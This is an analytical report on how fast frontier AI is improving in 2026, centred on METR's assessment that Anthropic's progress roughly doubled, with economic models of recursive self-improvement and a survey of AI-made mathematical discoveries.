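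Electricity becomes a problem if compute keeps growing faster than chips become more efficient. The largest AI sites of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If compute at such a site grew 2.6-fold a year and chips did 40% more work per watt each year, the site would need more than 6 gigawatts by 2029. Developers can spread the load over several sites, but each needs power lines, generators and local permission. Reuters attributed November's sell-off partly to worries that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

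A shortage of pretraining text looks less urgent than it did. On a rough estimate from late 2024, the supply of natural text would not seriously limit training until runs reached about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. A developer still at 10²⁶ could increase its training compute 4.5-fold a year for almost three years before reaching that level. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored reliably, and people or models have to build them. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify a fault in even one of them.

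Finally, developers can choose to go slower. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The article questions this account because nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one.

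## How much AI is speeding up its own development

Staff at AI laboratories use models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model might help produce its successor sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest anyone has come to measuring this effect. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's own use of AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can partly check the first conclusion, but they have to take much of the second on trust.

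### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data.

According to a METR summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's staff could see Anthropic data that included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys. They could also see which employees had contributed to which gains. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

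In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

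METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

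That judgement deserves some weight, partly because METR had not expected this result. METR explains that a marked speed-up would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the project's staff came to think that the pace had about doubled.

Anthropic's account of its own speed-up shows how much access to private information can matter. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's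 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall.

### From 15 points a year to 29

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newer trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15, so Anthropic gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it.

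The interval understates the uncertainty because it takes METR's analysis choices as given. Bot Mutiny reports that the multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A simpler reason to expect a lower figure is that OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2024 and early 2025, which makes the earlier trend steeper and leaves less room for a later speed-up.

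METR's overall estimate is a speedup of about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. This estimate also draws on the other internal evidence. At twice the earlier pace, a decade's progress would take five years, compared with nearly eight years at 1.3 times and a little over three at 3 times. METR limits the estimate to well-specified tasks, the kind that models are best at.

### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

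The estimated speedup depends heavily on the date chosen for the break when few models come after it. In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was the newest point on the chart, Anthropic tried two dates. Starting the new trend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, raised the rate of improvement from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. Starting it at Opus 4.6, from February, raised the rate from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The second trend covered models released only two months apart, so one unusually good model could greatly steepen it.

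Mythos Preview may well have been an outlier. It scored 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the same line. Todd pointed out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can get a one-time jump like that by training a much larger model, then return to its previous rate of improvement.

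These explanations predict different scores for later models. The best score would rise by another 7 or 8 points in the next six months after a single jump, but by 14 or 15 if the slope had doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz considers a single jump at Mythos a valid reading of the public models available when METR reported, though he was always sceptical of it.

The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. Anthropic gave METR scores for three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that it had finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Their scores kept rising at the faster rate. Adding them and other recent models raised the estimated multiplier from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

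But a jump and a steeper slope could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. The figure became 1.69 when the steeper slope began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it. The unreleased models are therefore evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but they don't establish whether the lasting multiplier is 1.9 or closer to 1.6.

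The score of Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's report, also suggests that progress has sped up. It was 9.5 points higher than Fable 5's score in June, while five months of progress at the old rate would have added about 6. Noise could explain much of the extra 3.5 points or so, but at least anyone can now test the model.

### What the 80% guess means

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, it still adds roughly the same number of points each year, so a faster gain must have another cause.

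METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI's share is a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8), and everything else contributes a factor of about 1.15. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more.

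The timing suggests that AI was not the sole cause of the faster trend. The trend starts in October 2025, before Mythos existed, and the research behind a new model usually begins months before its release. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks that AI's share has grown since then.

If so, a straight line since October 2025 needs explaining. If AI accounted for little of the speed-up at first and most of it a year later, while the total stayed at 1.9 times the old pace, some other source of progress must have faded as AI's contribution grew. That source could have been a one-off gain from a larger model or more reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the line may not be straight. dprkay suspects that the multiplier was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The chart has too few models, with too much error on each, to tell these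 possibilities apart.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity gains from AI rose throughout the year. The median estimate was 2-fold for Opus 4.6 in February. The average was 4-fold for Mythos Preview in April and about 6-fold for Mythos 5 a few months before October, when staff reported a 12-fold gain.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal, voluntary polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, which people answered quickly. The Mythos Preview poll had 130 responses. People chose from a fixed list of figures and were given a speed-up of 1.25 as an example, which may have influenced their choices. In its review of an earlier survey about Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of that survey had counted one missing answer as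 a no.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have far better models and far more practice than those developers had, so they are probably right that AI helps them, but their estimates of how much could still be very inaccurate.

Even an accurate answer can mislead, because people choose different work when AI makes it faster. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a detailed dashboard in a day that would have taken 12 days by hand. The work went 12 times as fast, but without AI the researcher would never have built the dashboard. The gain is the dashboard's value, which may be less than that of a day's ordinary research.

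Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain. Under this definition, the company would be equally happy to keep AI or to have every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including when thinking and in meetings. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Mythos Preview came close to that standard. Todd reports that Greenblatt's own estimate was about 1.6 times.

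A gain in labour also has to pass through the rest of the research process. Experiments need chips, and a training run doesn't finish sooner because the person who started it types faster. Greenblatt has suggested this rough rule:

$$S = L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here *S* is the speed-up in AI research, *L* is the speed-up in labour and *K* is the increase in compute available for research. If compute stays constant, doubling the pace of research requires a 3.5-fold speed-up in labour.

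If the 12-fold answers met Redwood's definition, this rule would put progress at 3.9 times its former pace, above METR's plausible range. Anthropic has used a much more cautious conversion, in which productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the pace. Under a formula of the same form fitted to that figure, a 12-fold rise would put progress at only 1.6 times its former pace. The same poll can therefore support very different conclusions about the company's pace, depending on how much a shortage of compute holds researchers back.

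Self-reported gains rose from 2-fold in February to 12-fold in October, which by Greenblatt's rule implies that progress should have become 2.7 times as fast. AECI scores so far don't suggest an increase that large, though some of the effect may not have reached finished models yet. The reported gains have probably grown faster than the real benefit.

### Eight times as much code

Code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's projects as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic dates the first rise to 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and a steeper one to 2026, when models started working alone for longer.

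Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, nevertheless worked out what it might imply for research, speaking only for himself. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, a researcher's total output is

$$R = C^{a} \times N^{1-a}$$

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else (reading, thinking, discussing results) and *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *a* at one half, the typical answer from people he asked, and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work at all. Eight times as much code then raises total output by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times.

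Kwa found that once the eightfold rise in code is known, the estimated speedup hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and ideas. This elasticity measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If it is low, extra code might be of little use without more ideas to go with it. The table shows the estimates for three values.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Rise in research output |
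|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 (the simple version above) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. That speed-up would free a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, researchers move most of their time to it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. These effects nearly cancel out.

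The result depends more on the share of time that coding took before AI. If that share was a third instead of a half, the simple version gives a gain of 2.0 instead of 2.8.

The estimated gain in research also depends on whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, roughly the middle of that range, the eightfold rise in code is really 4.4-fold, and the gain in research is 2.1-fold. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Those assumptions reduce the rise in code to 2.7-fold and the gain in research to 1.6-fold. Some of the new code also goes into products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and may do little for research.

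Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. That would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, or 1.3 times as fast under Rush's assumptions. The code figures are therefore consistent with METR's view that AI is now a substantial cause, but also with AI explaining less than half of a doubling.

Anthropic's figures for code output don't fit the idea that AI caused the original break. In the last quarter of 2025, the company's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Even if every extra line was as useful as before, the same calculation implies that overall progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.3. Output per person reached 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so most of AI's help should have appeared in models that Anthropic finished later in 2026.

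### Money, people and catching up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute isn't enough to settle this on its own, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff, and a larger staff can run more projects at once with or without AI.

Like training compute, these inputs would bend the line only if they were growing faster than before. dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR knew about these factors when it made its 80% guess.

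The effects of better AI and higher spending are also hard to separate. OpenAI's published figures suggest that AI use by its researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day, as dprkay reads the company's chart. If that spending helps a researcher finish sooner, the gain comes from both the AI and a budget that few research groups would have expected two years ago. Gains from better models remain when the budget stops growing, but continued gains from buying more AI labour require more money or lower prices. At list prices, only a few more doublings would make the bill hard for any company to afford, though the laboratories' own costs are probably much lower.

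Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may also have been catching up, through a gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already made in 2024. Nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents were not yet good enough. So a doubling of this size has happened at least once without much help from AI. Anthropic's speed-up also appears in Epoch's public index, so it isn't an artefact of the company's private tests.

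This explanation fits METR's lower multiplier of 1.4 for all developers, and fits the late-2025 timing better than one based on coding agents. It is harder to reconcile with the view of METR's staff, who saw data on reinforcement learning progress inside Anthropic and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. They could both be right if reinforcement learning caused most of the break in 2025 and AI assistance has since kept the pace from falling back.

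OpenAI says automation accounts for the smaller share of its faster progress in pretraining. This doesn't contradict METR's guess about Anthropic, because pretraining is only one part of building a model, but it is a reason not to apply the 80% figure to the whole industry.

### How the estimate could be wrong

METR lists three ways in which it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable results, where progress has probably been fastest. And Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup. For example, if the normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would give a multiplier of 1.6.

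It may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and an average over the past year would hide much of that rise. Further automation of research could speed up progress before the next set of scores shows it. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects outside the laboratory. This seems to conflict with the concern about checkable tasks, but both can be true at different times, because a few extra points may make little difference until a model becomes reliable enough to take over a whole job.

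METR also looked for anything likely to hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months and found no serious limit in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. However, METR says it is not confident in this result, and its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that progress will continue or only failed to find evidence that it will stop.

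## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast if the pace then stays level. Reaching ten times the pace before October 2025 therefore probably requires a software feedback loop in which, without extra hardware, better AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI.

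The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists who have modelled the process disagree that this is certain. Each improvement adds research capacity but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so progress accelerates only if capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### An equation for research that gets harder

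Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form, it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

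The returns parameter is *r* = *λ*/*β*. If research effort grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* becomes constant only when *A* doubles *r* times for every doubling of effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency twice.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A* to the power *λ* − *β*. That rate rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

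In an example where *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, an *r* of 2 makes the second doubling 1.4 times as hard. The workforce has also doubled by then, so the second doubling takes about four months. With an *r* of 0.5, the second doubling is four times as hard, so the same doubled workforce takes a year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
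| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 511 years |

Small differences in *r* around 1 have large effects after a few doublings. But an *r* of 1.2 gives only a mild acceleration at first, so proving that *r* is above 1 would not prove that a tenfold pace is close.

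If the top row continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 and a half months. Nobody expects that, because the tenth doubling would take only eight days, and a new model can't help with research until someone has trained it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the generation time stays the same. For example, if each generation took three months and the successive gains were twofold, fourfold and sixteenfold, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

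In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) thought developers could get around this problem, for example by continuing to improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

### The odds of ten years in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a model of this kind in a 2025 paper for Forethought to estimate how much the loop could speed up AI progress. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%. Both figures assume that AI can already replace every human researcher at an AI company, so they are not forecasts for a particular year.

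Each "year" is a year of AI progress at recent rates, from hardware and software combined, although the model holds hardware fixed. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so ten years of AI progress in one year means 20 years of software progress in that year.

They ran many simulations, each time drawing three numbers from wide ranges:

- how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research, from 2 to 32 times
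- the returns parameter *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6
- how far efficiency could still rise before reaching a limit, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

A simplified calculation comes close to both of their results. It ignores the limit and sets *r* to 1, so that the pace jumps once and then stays level. Compressing three years into one then requires an initial speed-up of 6, and compressing ten requires 20. If the initial speed-up is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 2 and 32, it has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20.

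So the three-year estimate comes largely from the assumed initial jump, but the ten-year estimate depends on more than that. Davidson and Houlden count recent progress as about one order of magnitude a year, so ten years of progress requires ten orders of magnitude, and in roughly half the simulations the limit is lower than that. This would cut the 17% to about 8%. The simulations in which *r* is above 1, and progress speeds up after the initial jump, raise it to about 20%.

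The limit is the most speculative of the three inputs, since it rests on interviews about how much better than a human brain software could become. A wider range for it would leave more room for very large explosions. But the assumed initial speed-up could be too high. Davidson recently estimated that automation makes overall progress two or three times as fast. If chips keep contributing as before, that implies software progress three to five times as fast, compared with eight times in the middle of the 2025 range.

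### From better models to more research labour

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Davidson reassessed each link in the feedback loop, in which better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop.

Davidson became much more confident in the supply of labour. A moderate rise in ECI scores seems to have come with a large rise in the useful research work that AI does. This inference depends on METR's uncertain guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up.

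Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this link would have to be. In their model, the loop sustains an acceleration without extra human labour or training compute if

$$r \times a \times b > 1$$

where *a* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and *b* is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. They take *b* as 6.5, from the historical relationship between compute and ECI scores. They take *r* as 1, because algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year while research staff and the supply of chips also roughly tripled. That leaves *a* needing to exceed about 0.15.

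For the speed-up to feed on itself, each new ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The observed figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from the period when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI had since made staff four times as productive, as an Anthropic survey suggested in April 2026, productivity would have risen by 9% per point. In later surveys, between February and October, the reported gains rose by a similar 9% or 10% for each point on Anthropic's own index.

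Those surveys probably overstate the benefit, and they cover only labour. Under Greenblatt's rule, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, a 9% gain in labour raises total research effort by about 5%.

But the 15% threshold assumes that *r* is 1, a value that comes from rounding two uncertain growth rates, for efficiency and research effort, to threefold a year. If efficiency has been growing sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, *r* becomes 1.6 and the threshold drops to just over 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would put the threshold near 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

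The calculation therefore suggests only that the acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining. The gain per point is also probably rising. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI research, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped a good deal.

### From more labour to more research

The strongest argument against a software explosion is that labour can't replace experiments. To find out whether an idea will improve a large model, researchers have to train models with and without it, and each run occupies chips that other researchers want. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have far more ideas but no more capacity to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

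How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Rise in labour | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
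| 12-fold | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Upper limit | None | 16 | 2 | 1 |

Some economists think the elasticity is near zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing. Davidson argues that the twofold speed-up rules out this extreme view, because labour grew faster and compute did not. This is a reasonable reading if AI labour caused the speed-up, but it is less secure if Anthropic also spent more on experiments.

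Even on the favourable reading, a twofold speed-up can't show what happens next. Elasticities of 1 and 0.8 give almost the same result with four times as much labour, but with 1,000 times as much, an elasticity of 1 gives four times as much research as 0.8. Davidson always found it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later than that it would block any speed-up, and the new evidence has barely changed that view.

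Historical data haven't settled the question either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of a standard production model to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute looked like good substitutes in one version but strong complements in the other, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

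Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around costly experiments too. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early or find small tests that predict large results. Better algorithms also make it cheaper to train a model of any given ability, which allows more experiments with models of that ability. But none of this helps much if only experiments near the frontier are informative.

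### Algorithms that need larger scale

A fixed stock of chips would cause another problem if the best algorithms only work well in very large training runs, as the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version:

$$C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises *C* from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. An automated laboratory could therefore discover better algorithms that it doesn't have enough compute to use.

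The real effect is probably less severe. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If a developer with a fixed stock of chips could achieve only the slower rate with the same research effort, its *r* would be less than half as high. That could easily be enough to make the loop fade instead of accelerate.

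However, laboratories have looked for algorithms that work at larger scales because they planned to scale up. If their compute were fixed, they would have good reason to look for improvements that work at their current scale, as university groups do now. Nobody knows how many such improvements exist. Davidson counts METR's failure to find any serious obstacle at Anthropic as some evidence against the scale problem, but Anthropic's compute is still growing.

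### From more research to better models

Diminishing returns are normal in research. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady technological growth has required more and more researchers, and studies of software have also found that ideas get harder to find. The loop can overcome this only if it adds research effort fast enough.

Davidson thinks the recent speed-up shows that the returns to research are slightly higher than expected. Some of the faster progress came without much more effort, because reinforcement learning made gains easier to find. On this argument, anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should instead raise their estimate of the returns to research, since something must have produced the extra progress.

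That goes a little too far. If reinforcement learning was a one-off gain, it made past research more productive without improving the returns to future research. Any part of the speed-up that came from extra hiring and spending also doesn't strengthen a software-only loop, because investors and customers supplied the money.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows more directly how quickly ideas run out. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that the typical improvement and the work behind it had changed little since January 2025. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work.

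Taken literally, constant effort for each percentage gain means that *β* is close to zero and ideas aren't getting harder to find, which surprised METR. But the central idea originated in the speedrun in only about a third of the records since January 2025. The rest relied on ideas imported or adapted from elsewhere. The 16 hours don't include the research that produced those ideas, and a laboratory at the frontier has fewer people to borrow from.

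AI agents, unlike the human contributors, hit diminishing returns almost immediately. In METR's test, the better models found a few cheap improvements, then made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times may therefore add little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that can reach only the lower branches of an apple tree.

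Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and the robot can reach 200. It picks those very cheaply, and a second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick. A taller model that reaches 300 adds another 100 and then stops too. People can still pick the rest, so the robots save money but don't make the high branches any easier to reach. A feedback loop would require the apples picked by each robot to be enough to build a taller one, and a succession of small gains might not be enough.

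METR's test isn't enough to show that agents are stuck in this way. It measured agents working without people, and a researcher who directs them might achieve much more than either could alone. The agents also started from a version that earlier AI systems had contributed to. AI agents share credit for four of the 77 records, and none of their ideas was deep, but most recent human contributions weren't deep either. One agent found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

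### A spurt or a lasting acceleration

Another possibility is that AI speeds up only the parts of model development that are easy to check. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so the whole process becomes about twice as efficient. Making that step even cheaper would then save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which the loop accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

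Chip software that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can also become at most twice as fast. A model that became extraordinarily good at tasks with such limits could produce an impressive year of progress and then a disappointing one. It might also get much better at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms while improving slowly at everything else, because the feedback loop depends only on the abilities used in AI research.

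In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, chips and suitable experiments, along with narrow abilities, as reasons an acceleration could slow down and end. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson is similarly uncertain, arguing that the twofold speed-up makes an accelerating loop more likely but that it "still could go either way".

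### When the money joins in

All of this assumes a fixed amount of hardware, but developers can also earn more money from better AI and spend it on chips, data and experiments. This second loop could relieve the shortages that hold back the first. It is slower because factories and power lines take years to build, but companies already use their revenue to pay for more compute.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two loops in a model of the whole economy. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. If the pace rose along a simple hyperbola, it would pass ten times its starting value after about five years and five months, and most of the acceleration would come in the last few months. Explosive growth is still possible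 in the model when there are bottlenecks, but only if AI takes over tasks fast enough to keep ahead of them.

That result shows that weak loops can add up to a strong one, but not that the real loops are strong enough, because some of the most important figures are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research, which is one way to estimate how strongly that research depends on AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies track how they divide their compute and spending between people and machines, and that governments collect these figures confidentially.

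A cheaper way to estimate the compute bottleneck would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress if they doubled only their researchers, only their chips, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave most of the benefit of doubling both, a software loop would have a good chance of accelerating on existing hardware. If it gave very little of that benefit, a tenfold pace would require more chips.

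## The run of AI-made discoveries and what it shows about pace

People have made even larger claims about AI discoveries than about AI ability, though a more able model doesn't necessarily make more discoveries. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, and Altman announced "a new era of discovery", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who thought it was probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history.

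The number of discoveries depends on how they are counted. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. By another count, the release solved 90 of the 500 open problems that the website ProofAtlas ranks as the most important in mathematics. In their statements, neither Altman nor Gans gave a figure for an ordinary year to compare with the claimed record.

### From protein shapes to original proofs

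The number of AI discoveries already depended on the choice of unit in 2022. That July, Google DeepMind expanded the public database of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, from about a million structures to more than 200 million. Someone could count that as 200 million discoveries or as one. Google's *9 ways AI is advancing science* treats protein structure prediction as a single "grand challenge" that had gone unsolved for 50 years.

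Google DeepMind's next successes came from problems where a computer could score each candidate answer. AlphaTensor, announced in October 2022, looked for ways to multiply two grids of numbers with fewer multiplications. For four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it cut the number from 49 to 47. FunSearch, announced in December 2023, used a language model to write short programs and another program to score their output. FunSearch found 512 points in a special eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, where the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to longer programs. It found a way to multiply four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

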